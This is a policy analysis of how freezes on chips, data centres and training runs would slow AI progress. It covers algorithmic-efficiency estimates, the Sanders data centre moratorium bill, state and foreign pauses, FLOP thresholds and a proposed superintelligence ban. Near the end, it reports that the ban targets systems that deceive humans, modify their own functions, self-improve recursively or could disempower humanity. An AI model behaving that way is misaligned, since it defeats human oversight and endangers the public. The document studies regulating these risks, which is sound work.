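Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from models that reached similar results with different amounts of compute, and they often have to guess how much compute a company used.

The figure of 3× a year comes mainly from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023. It starts with an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The researchers let the effective values of both quantities grow at constant yearly rates and looked for the rates that best fitted hundreds of published models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) finds the result close to two other estimates, one of them a guess of about 4× from Amodei. But Epoch AI points out that statistical models of this kind falsely assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any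 given moment.

The figure of 6× comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and most become useless within a few years because models start to get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale of capability. They then assumed this relationship:

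*capability = k × log(training compute) + b*

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a yearly gain of about 6×.

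The weak point is *k*, because a small change in it greatly changes the exponential. The estimated gain is 4× a year based on one Llama generation and 20× based on another, and the full range runs from 1× (no progress) to 50×. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama generation that gave the highest figure, but found no strong reason to exclude it.

The same work allows a more direct estimate of what a freeze would do. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3 with compute held fixed. At that rate, capability would still rise by about 0.45 units during an 18-month freeze on training compute, roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 and Claude Opus 4 of May 2025. The freeze would therefore prevent a little less than half of the progress.

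Much higher figures exist for how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, estimates this rate. For each level of a benchmark index, the author drew a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The author expects about 20-fold over the coming year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

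Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers can learn from the leader's outputs and know that the goal is possible. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match a given capability falls. The individual trends are very noisy, with one falling about twofold a year and another about 30,000-fold. In the discussion under the article, a critic argued that two models trained with unusually wasteful amounts of compute had driven the result. Without them, the median was still 16-fold and the average 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. However, later models may have trained on material close to the test questions, and many of them compute for longer when someone uses them, which moves part of the compute out of training. Even so, the critic's own forecast implied that the compute needed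 to match one recent model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

In a freeze, the frontier rate shows how far the leading companies could advance on the chips they already have, and the catch-up rate shows how soon smaller groups could reach today's level. At a catch-up rate of 20-fold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁴ after 18 months. Smaller groups would be gaining on leaders who were making little or no progress, and an inspector who watched only the largest clusters would miss this.

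Epoch AI's own best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Epoch AI warns in its review that the number "might change depending on the day". The estimate is understandably higher than those for pretraining alone, but it has the least data behind it because companies publish very little about their post-training compute.

### Whether better methods need more chips

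All of these rates come from years when developers were adding chips quickly. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a freeze on chips might also slow improvements in methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A limit on chips would affect all of those experiments, while a limit on the size of training runs would not affect most of them.

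Barnett's catalogue suggests that the effect would be small. For each of 36 pretraining inventions, he looked up how much compute its inventors had used in the original paper. About half would still have been possible if a rule had capped every researcher at eight of Nvidia's leading H100 chips. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about as many. A quarter of the inventions needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The freezes discussed in 2026 would be far looser than these caps, leaving the large companies with hundreds of thousands of chips.

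But Barnett counted only published experiments. He left out failures, most of the later work to check that an idea still holds at full scale, secret methods from closed laboratories, and everything from post-training. The compute behind a typical invention has also been growing by about 2.5× a year. If that continued for 18 months, a typical experiment would need about four times as much compute, and a fixed stock of chips could run only a quarter as many. Researchers would economise, so the loss would probably be smaller.

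*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger reason to expect a slowdown. The researchers trained small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade and measured how much compute each invention saved. Most saved a modest amount regardless of model size. The large exception was the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. Compared with the older LSTM design, it cut the compute needed about 8-fold for an easy target and 29-fold for a harder one. Extending the trend to the amounts of training compute used in 2023 gives a 352-fold reduction. A better way of dividing compute between model size and training data gave another 3.7-fold reduction at that scale, and everything else they included gave 2.6-fold.

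Multiplied together, these savings come to about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1× a year. Counted in doublings, 88% of the total came from the two changes whose benefits grow with scale. Some of the progress that other researchers attributed to a steady stream of new ideas may therefore have come from using a few older ones at larger scale. A freeze on compute would stop those benefits from growing. The remaining improvements add only about 9% a year, which would raise effective compute by 14% over an 18-month freeze.

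That would be a far more effective freeze than the usual estimates imply, but there are good reasons not to rely on it. Gundlach and colleagues tested models of at most 29 million weights and extrapolated far beyond them. They did no experiments on training data or post-training, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the recent progress. Capabilities also rose in the year before Epoch AI's review without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if old ideas improve models only when training compute grows.

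The Transformer also shows why a cap on chips would do little to prevent the next major idea. Barnett estimates that its inventors used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 11 hours at full speed. Developers then needed years of growing budgets to get the full benefit. During a freeze, researchers could still find such an idea and would get some of the benefit at once. They would get the rest only once they could build again, which is one source of the overhang at the end of a freeze.

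A model by Cunningham and colleagues gives a rough way to estimate how fast efficiency would grow during a freeze. In the model, efficiency grows at the same rate as research effort, which depends on the growth in researchers and in chips, averaged according to how much companies spend on each. They estimate that effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year. Suppose half the research budget goes on people, and a freeze stops the growth in chips but not in staff. The exponential growth rate then halves, and efficiency rises 1.7× a year, or 2.3× in 18 months. If people account for a third of the budget, the 18-month figure drops to 1.7×.

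Both figures could be too high, because a company with no new chips has less reason to triple its staff. But the formula describes the long run, and a slowdown would take time to arrive because researchers would still have all their existing chips when the freeze began. The table shows each estimate of yearly growth at its full rate and at half the exponential rate.

| Source of the estimate | Growth per year | 18 months at the full rate | 18 months at half the rate |
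|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 3.0× | 1.7× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 5.2× | 2.3× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 14.7× | 3.8× |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 31.6× | 5.6× |

The evidence best supports a two- to fivefold rise over an 18-month freeze on chips, with more uncertainty above that range than below it. A near standstill is possible if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale and nobody finds another advance as large as the Transformer. But even the smallest increase in the table would take a fishing fleet about 28 years. Limiting the number of chips alone can't hold capability still for more than a few months.

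### When AI does the research

The estimates so far mostly describe research by people. Cunningham and colleagues also ask when AI's own contribution would make progress speed up without any new staff or chips, conditions close to those in a freeze. They measure capability on an index from Epoch AI, on which a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For progress to speed up in this way, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double the productivity of AI research, a gain of about 15% per point. Based on what engineers report about their own work, they estimate that the recent gain was about 9% per point, and they believe it is rising.

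The calculation is rough, and conditions are changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In November it published a record of how well its models predict text before post-training. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' prediction error on a fixed set of OpenAI's code had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding four years.

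This does not show that AI now drives the research. OpenAI credits the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. It is also unclear how much of the acceleration came from better methods and how much from more chips. In reactions collected by Zvi Mowshowitz, an employee of the AI testing organisation METR, writing in a personal capacity, thought that compute efficiency was a very large part of the wider speed-up in AI research, while Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki nevertheless expects that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. If AI doubled the exponential rate, growth of 3× a year would become 9×, and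 effective compute would rise 27-fold during an 18-month freeze.

A freeze on chips would limit AI researchers more than human ones, however. People can think without a data centre, but every AI researcher runs on chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments or customers. With a fixed stock of chips, a company can add AI researchers only by taking compute from other uses or by running more of them on each chip. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt to measure whether extra research labour can make up for missing experiments was inconclusive. If it can, AI could speed up progress throughout a freeze; otherwise, a company could have thousands of AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas.

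## Freezing the construction of data centres

The simplest way to limit a country's chips is to stop companies from building the data centres that house them. A large data centre needs land, permits and a grid connection, and it is hard to hide. The industry measures data centres in megawatts of electricity, and one megawatt runs roughly 700 chips of the same class as Nvidia's H100, including their cooling. Several governments have already frozen construction or the approvals it needs, nearly always to protect power, water or land. A bill in the US Congress would freeze construction largely because of AI itself.

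### The Data Center Moratorium Act

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in March 2026. His office called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in its announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, in June.

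Under the bill, any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale" is an AI data centre, however little power it draws. A site above 20 megawatts also counts, whatever its use, if it can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or if it cools its hardware with liquid. These features are good signs of AI equipment, since a server with eight H100s needs about 10 kilowatts. But the definition would also cover a supercomputer used for weather forecasting, and the bill has no exemption for research.

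Connected sites under common control count as one, so a company couldn't avoid the freeze by dividing a campus into 19-megawatt pieces. It might still try building separate air-cooled halls of that size around a state, each with room for about 13,000 chips. Whether this would work depends on the meaning of "at scale", which the bill doesn't define.

From the day the bill became law, the construction or upgrading of these sites could not "commence or proceed". "Proceed" covers half-finished projects, and the bill makes no exception for them, whatever legal rights their owners may have. The bill also doesn't define "upgrading". It counts server racks as part of a data centre, so filling an old hall with newer racks would probably be an upgrade, while replacing a broken chip with an identical one probably wouldn't. If regulators forbade every replacement that raised a site's computing power,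 the bill would stop existing data centres from switching to faster chips, as well as stopping construction.

The Commerce Department would also have to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI generally, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill requires for the United States. No country has all of those laws, so the ban would at first apply to every country, including allies. The ban has no end date and would outlast the construction freeze for any country whose laws still fell short.

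The export ban would make it much harder for American companies to build abroad the data centres they couldn't build at home. Its effect on foreign companies is less certain, because TSMC can ship chips from Taiwan to another Asian country without their entering the United States. To block those shipments, American officials would have to claim authority over the chips because they use US designs or were made with US tools.

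Every quarter the Energy Department would publish a report on each site's finances, energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs, among other things. It could inspect sites and issue subpoenas, though the bill sets no fine for building during the freeze. The bill doesn't require the reports to include how many chips a site has or whether they are training models or serving users. Readers could estimate the number of chips from the electricity use, but they couldn't tell from the reports whether the AI race had slowed.

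The freeze would last until Congress passed laws that met certain conditions. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before their release, include policies to prevent AI from displacing workers, and give the public a share of the industry's wealth. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the freeze.

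Of the bill's conditions for lifting the moratorium, only the express ending matters in practice, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium in one sentence and ignore the others. If Congress did nothing, the freeze would continue indefinitely. Unlike the Alaskan moratorium on groundfish vessels, the bill has no expiry date to alert officials that the permanent rules are late. Requiring approval before release would also miss models that a company uses only internally, including those it uses to build later models.

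### Support and opposition after the midterms

In July 2026 few members of Congress supported a moratorium, according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026). The House version had nine Democratic co-sponsors when it was introduced, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports that voters in 10 states also decided 41 ballot measures on data centres and backed some form of restriction in all but one. In exit polls quoted in MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*, 76% of voters opposed new data centres in their communities.

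Two weeks after the election, a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass the bill. The group included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee that would examine most of the bill, has also supported a moratorium. At least one Republican senator, Josh Hawley, wants one too, though Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that his reasons are unclear. A House vote in 2027 is now quite possible.

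The bill is still unlikely to become law soon. Both versions lapse when the current Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). They would normally need 60 votes to end debate, and 67 to override a veto by President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centres.

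Congress also has milder options. The Senate has voted 62 to 33 to make sites above 20 megawatts pay more of the cost of expanding the grid (TechRadar, *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*, 2026). Representative Greg Landsman's planned "mega" bill would add rules on water use and secrecy agreements (Saxena, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*, 2026). Such laws would make data centres more expensive to build but would not cap their number.

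The bill's supporters want it for different reasons. Sanders talks about lost jobs and the future of humanity. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quotes Representative Chellie Pingree on energy prices, a strained grid, and dirty air and water. This range of concerns helps the bill attract votes, but it could make the freeze fragile. If Congress made data centres pay the costs they impose on others, supporters concerned about electricity bills might be satisfied, and the bill's demands on AI safety could lose their majority.

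Some opponents of a freeze argue that it would help China catch up in AI. This answers the AI-based case for a freeze, unlike the argument that politicians are blaming data centres for their own failure to modernise the grid. Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*, says that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and that China's AI computing capacity grew by 146% in a year. If these figures are right, and China kept up that pace while the United States added no compute for 18 months, China's stock would grow almost fourfold and the American lead would shrink from about sevenfold to less than twofold.

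That would be a serious drawback of a freeze by one country. But Lacalle also says that China's main constraint is its access to advanced chips, and new buildings don't supply those. If China couldn't get enough chips, the American lead would shrink more slowly. The bill's export ban would make them even harder to get.

### Singapore and Dublin

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. Data centres were using about 7% of the country's electricity by 2020, and the government wanted time to decide how to ration land and power on a small island. It lifted the pause in January 2022 but let companies build again only through a competition based on energy efficiency and economic benefit. In 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts of capacity to four applicants, compared with the roughly 1,400 megawatts the country already had. In 2024 it published a plan to offer at least another 300 megawatts.

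Meanwhile, developers went across the border to the Malaysian state of Johor. It had about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021 and more than 1,000 by 2024, counting projects that were only planned or under construction. This is over ten times what Singapore awarded in its first round, but not all of it was displaced from Singapore. The AI boom began in the same years, Johor had cheaper land and power, and Singapore could never have housed everything built there. The pause probably sent the first wave of developers to Johor, but others might have followed anyway.

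Ireland restricted new data centres around Dublin because of strain on the electricity grid. In 2021 the energy regulator told grid operators to judge data centres by their location and by whether they could generate their own power or cut their demand when supplies were tight. EirGrid, which runs the transmission grid, in effect stopped offering new connections around the capital and expected that to continue until about 2028. Some developers then planned their own gas-fired power stations, which shifted their demand to the gas network.

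The Irish freeze didn't stop growth, because data centres that already had connection contracts kept using more of their contracted capacity. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity use rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. Counting only new connections would have overstated how well the freeze limited growth.

### State and local freezes in the United States

New York has also paused state environmental permits for data centres that use or could use at least 50 megawatts, under an order that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 14 July 2026, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). The pause applies to incomplete applications, including those for expansions, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026).

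State officials are using the pause to study data centres' effects on electricity, water, air and noise. By 12 February 2027, they must also publish a plan for connecting large users to the grid, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The governor's press release said the pause would last up to a year, but another law firm, Phillips Lytle (2026), pointed out that the order sets no deadline for the environmental study that must be completed before the pause ends.

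It is unclear how much construction the order has stopped. As of May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 megawatts of data centres to New York's grid. Yet only six data centres were in the planning stages in February, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), so many of the grid requests may be speculative. The order probably delays one real project, a 500-megawatt site in Genesee County mentioned in WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). On the day of the signing, an industry group predicted that companies would take their investments elsewhere.

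New York's legislature had already passed a stricter one-year moratorium. It covers data centres of 20 megawatts or more and exempts only public research, according to BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026). The bill also contains some of the permanent rules, such as separate electricity and water rates for data centres and a requirement to use 90% renewable energy by 2040. Putting the freeze and the permanent rules in one law avoids the risk that the rules are never passed. In early December the bill was on its way to the governor (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026).

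The Texas pause was larger and shorter. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the grid and paused approvals of large connections. In September he extended the pause to environmental permits, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). The pause applied to projects of 75 megawatts or more, according to Lacalle. KERA News reported in *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) that about 300 large data centres faced possible delays, but that many other projects fell outside the order.

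Collins reports in *Abbott puts the brakes on data center permits* that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was considering requests for more than 474 gigawatts. Demand on the Texas grid peaked at about 85 gigawatts in 2023, so most of these data centres will never be built. An audit that removed the speculative requests could even help serious developers connect sooner.

Abbott wanted data centres to pay for their own grid connections and report their water use, and he planned to ask the legislature to write such rules into law. The pause ended after about three or four months, once ERCOT finished its audit. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, the audit's findings were still unpublished when reviews resumed, and state regulators have since issued a permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. Abbott lost re-election, and his successor,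 Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium that would last until the legislature passes stricter rules.

Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium, but the governor vetoed it because it didn't exempt one town's project. According to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026), lawmakers in New Mexico have partly copied the Maine bill and are also considering an 18-month freeze. One of the lawmakers drafting the permanent rules expects the rulemaking to take 18 to 24 months, so the freeze could expire up to six months before the rules are ready. Another, Senator Carrie Hamblen, says developers across the country are already "trying to get in before they have to start playing by the rules".

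Santa Fe, Socorro, Sierra County and Grant County in New Mexico already have local moratoria. Nationally, the partisan American Journal News says that "hundreds of municipalities" have banned data centre development. That figure is imprecise and doesn't separate permanent bans from temporary pauses. The 41 ballot measures in November are a firmer indication of how fast the idea is spreading, though they also include both kinds.

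### Why freezing permits works slowly

New York and Texas both froze approvals, so projects that already had their permits could continue. According to Lacalle, a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States takes around 24 months to build. If a state issued no permits for 18 months, data centres approved before the freeze would keep opening at the usual rate until month 24, six months after the freeze ended. The gap in openings would run from month 24 to month 42.

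A delay like this suits a state that wants to plan its grid, because the new demand for power arrives later and under better rules. It would be almost useless for slowing AI development while Congress writes a law. The federal bill would take effect at once because it would stop work already under way, but it would also leave companies paying for half-built data centres.

The thresholds have the same problem, because a site that draws a modest amount of power by the grid's standards can still be a serious training centre for an AI developer. A site just under New York's 50-megawatt threshold has room for about 34,000 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the developer gets 40% of that in practice, the site could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 weeks. Probably only the largest runs of 2025 exceeded that size.

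These freezes show that a government can stop approvals quickly, since Hochul and Abbott each needed only an order, and that many voters will support it. The freezes are poor evidence of what would happen in a race to develop AI, however. A governor who wants to protect the local water supply succeeds even if the data centre moves to the next state, but a freeze meant to slow AI fails in that case. Training is also easier to move than most of what data centres do, because a model can train for three months on another continent, while a bank's servers may need to be close to its customers.

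None of the officials was trying to reduce competition between developers either, so we can't learn from their freezes whether a company that stopped building would trust its rivals to stop too.

### What a freeze on buildings leaves free

Under a freeze on new grid connections, companies could still add compute by replacing the chips in old data halls. If new chips do three times as much work with the same electricity, refitting a 100-megawatt hall with them triples its compute. Heat is the main obstacle, because the newest systems draw more than 100 kilowatts per rack and need liquid cooling, which many old halls lack. Installing the pipes is a big job, and the federal bill would probably forbid it as an upgrade.

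A construction freeze gives data centre owners a reason to replace chips sooner if new chips are still easy to get, because old chips take up scarce space and power that better ones could use. A ban on new chips would give owners a reason to keep old ones longer.

Companies can also build elsewhere, which a state cannot prevent, and a state may struggle to block construction on federal land within its borders. The Trump administration wants data centres on public lands, partly to bypass state and local opposition, according to American Journal News. The federal bill would cover those sites and use its export ban to counter building abroad, so it would be much harder to escape than any of the state freezes.

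The hardest gap to close in a construction freeze is that companies can still do more training in the data centres they already have. The same chips can often train a model or serve its users, and a company can switch them from one to the other without planning permission. For example, a company with a million chips, 20% of them training models and the rest serving customers, could double the number used for training by switching a quarter of the others.

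| Serving chips moved to training | Chips in training | Chips left for customers | Increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1× |
| A quarter | 400,000 | 600,000 | 2× |
| Half | 600,000 | 400,000 | 3× |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0 | 5× |

The company could multiply its training compute by five without a new building if it switched all its existing chips to training. At the usual 3.3-fold yearly growth in chips, the same increase would take about 16 months, so the switch would cancel most of the effect that an 18-month construction freeze would have on training.

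A company that moved every chip would have nothing to sell, so the fivefold increase is an upper limit. But the first doubling would take only a quarter of the chips that serve customers. A company might well accept that loss if it suspected its rival of doing the same, especially if it expected the better model to win the customers back. However, a freeze would also make computing for customers scarcer, so each chip serving them would earn more, which would give companies a reason not to move it.

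How much a company can gain depends on how it divides its chips today:

*largest possible increase = 1 ÷ share of chips already in training*

In Larsen and Dean's illustrative breakdown, a developer uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers, so moving all the customer compute to research would raise research compute by only about 30%. But large cloud companies have far more chips doing other work, and could rent them to a developer. Not all of these would be suitable, since training a large model requires very fast connections between thousands of chips, and some chips and data halls are designed only for serving users.

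Developers could also make a single training run bigger without taking chips away from customers. If final runs use only a tenth of a company's research compute, as they apparently did at OpenAI in 2024, the company could in principle make them ten times larger by giving up its experiments and other research, though it would then stop finding better methods. It could also train for longer, since a 12-month run uses four times as much compute as a three-month run on the same chips.

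A construction freeze limits how many chips a country can eventually run, but it does little about training in the first year unless another rule limits how companies use the chips they already have. Larsen and Dean's 15% limit on capability research is one such rule, but Sanders's bill contains nothing like it. The bill's sponsors could at least make any shift toward training visible by requiring the Energy Department's quarterly reports to include how many AI chips each site has and what share of their time goes to training.

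## Freezing training runs and capability levels

Under a construction freeze, companies could still move their existing chips into training. A limit on training itself would close that loophole, but it would have to be defined. Since 2023, people have proposed defining it by a named model, a number of computing operations, the opening of a new regulator, a score for predicting text, or a number of days after each new model.

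### A named model as the ceiling

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide to Sanders's data centre bill, quotes the request.

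"More powerful than GPT-4" is easy to understand but hard to measure. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's size or training compute, so a rival couldn't calculate whether its next model would be stronger. The rival could give both models the same exams, but only after training its own, when it might already have broken the rule. It would also be unclear whether a model that wrote better code than GPT-4 but worse French was more powerful.

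No leading developer announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. In May Google said it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and in July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI. But nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 within the six months, so someone who followed only public releases could have concluded that the laboratories had complied.

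The ceiling would also have affected companies unequally. OpenAI had already reached it, so it would have had to stop advancing while its rivals trained until they caught up. A capability ceiling therefore removes the leader's advantage, unlike a freeze on boats, which favours existing owners.

### Why a FLOP threshold ages

A regulator could replace "more powerful than GPT-4" with a number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can calculate the size of a training run in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the planned time, so a FLOP limit applies before the model exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of training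 and restrict dangerous research.

A compute limit weakens over time because the same number of FLOP produces a better model each year. The table shows this effect on a limit set at GPT-4's level, assuming methods improved threefold a year, which is in the middle of the estimates for pretraining.

| Years after the limit | FLOP needed to match GPT-4 | What 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP achieves, in 2023 terms |
|---|---|---|
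| 0 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10²³ | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |

After three years, a developer just under the limit could train a model that would have taken 27 times as much compute in 2023. To hold capability still, the regulator would have to lower the threshold by two thirds every year. With chips running at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a developer would need about 6,400 chips for three months to reach the original threshold, but only about 240 to reach the year-three threshold. Many universities and ordinary companies could get 240 chips, so the regulator would have to find far more runs, most of them harmless.

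Leaving the threshold unchanged causes a different problem, because chips get cheaper. A limit that covers a handful of laboratories in its first year may cover hundreds of firms training routine models a few years later, and still not stop a well-run laboratory from building a dangerous model just below it.

Distillation also makes the count less reliable, because a small model trained on a large model's outputs benefits from the large model's compute, while its own run may stay well under the limit. The regulator could add the large model's FLOP to the total, but then almost any model that learned from another company's chatbot might exceed the threshold.

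Algorithmic progress matters little in a short freeze. If efficiency triples each year, the permitted compute can do about 1.7 times as much after six months, and a regulator could allow for that by setting a lower threshold at the start. A FLOP limit meant to last three years needs scheduled reductions or a second measure that accounts for better methods.

### A pause until a regulator exists

From 2023, several companies made promises of their own. Anthropic said that year that it would pause scaling or delay deployment if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Senator Sanders's office quotes Meta and OpenAI as saying in 2025 that they would stop development if they could no longer operate their technology safely. Sanders's office complained that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back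 this up. OpenAI did pause work on its most capable models later in the month of that complaint, but it decided for itself when to stop and resume.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would take that decision away from the companies. Its sponsors, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 23 September 2026. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they unveiled the bill that day, and their second press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, states that they "today introduced" it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives 3 September, but Sanders's office still called it "forthcoming legislation" on that day.

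The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban applies to superintelligence, which the sponsors described differently in the first announcement and the second release. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from the first announcement, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A lawyer could have argued that this covered products already on sale. In the second release, superintelligence has to exceed human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Neither makes clear whether a model has to beat an average adult or a leading specialist, a difference that could amount to several years of progress.

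The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Current models can already deceive people to some extent, so the ban's reach depends heavily on how much deception qualifies. Casar said on a press call that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

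The temporary part is a pause on "advanced AI", a term Sanders and Casar don't define in their summary. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says it covers systems that meet "certain technical requirements", and Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI. If the requirement were a FLOP threshold, increasingly capable models would get through over a pause that could last years. A test of finished models would come too late to stop anyone from training them.

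The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set up safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Congress wouldn't need to vote again to end it, though it would to lift Sanders's freeze on data centres. But setting up a regulator takes time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. On the same timetable, the pause on advanced AI would last about two and a half years.

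AI companies would have good reason to push for the department to open quickly, because they couldn't resume until it did. This is an advantage over a freeze that ends only when Congress acts. But the companies would welcome any rules that ended the pause, and so might a president who disliked it. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". His appointees could end the pause within months by adopting weak rules, unless the law set a minimum standard for them. In their summary, the sponsors ask only for "clear rules" that ensure safe development.

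Once the pause ended, the bill would work as a licence system. Companies would submit plans before developing a qualifying model and obtain approval before deploying it. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or shut it down. The requirement for plans would apply even to models that a company uses only internally, which Sanders's data centre bill does not cover.

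The sponsors threaten companies with a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forcing a company to dissolve and give up its charter. Company decision-makers who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could individuals acting on their own. Companies could also forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved in a violation. Forfeiture may be the most useful of these penalties because it takes away the model the company broke the law to build, whereas a court might never dissolve a company that serves hundreds of millions of people.

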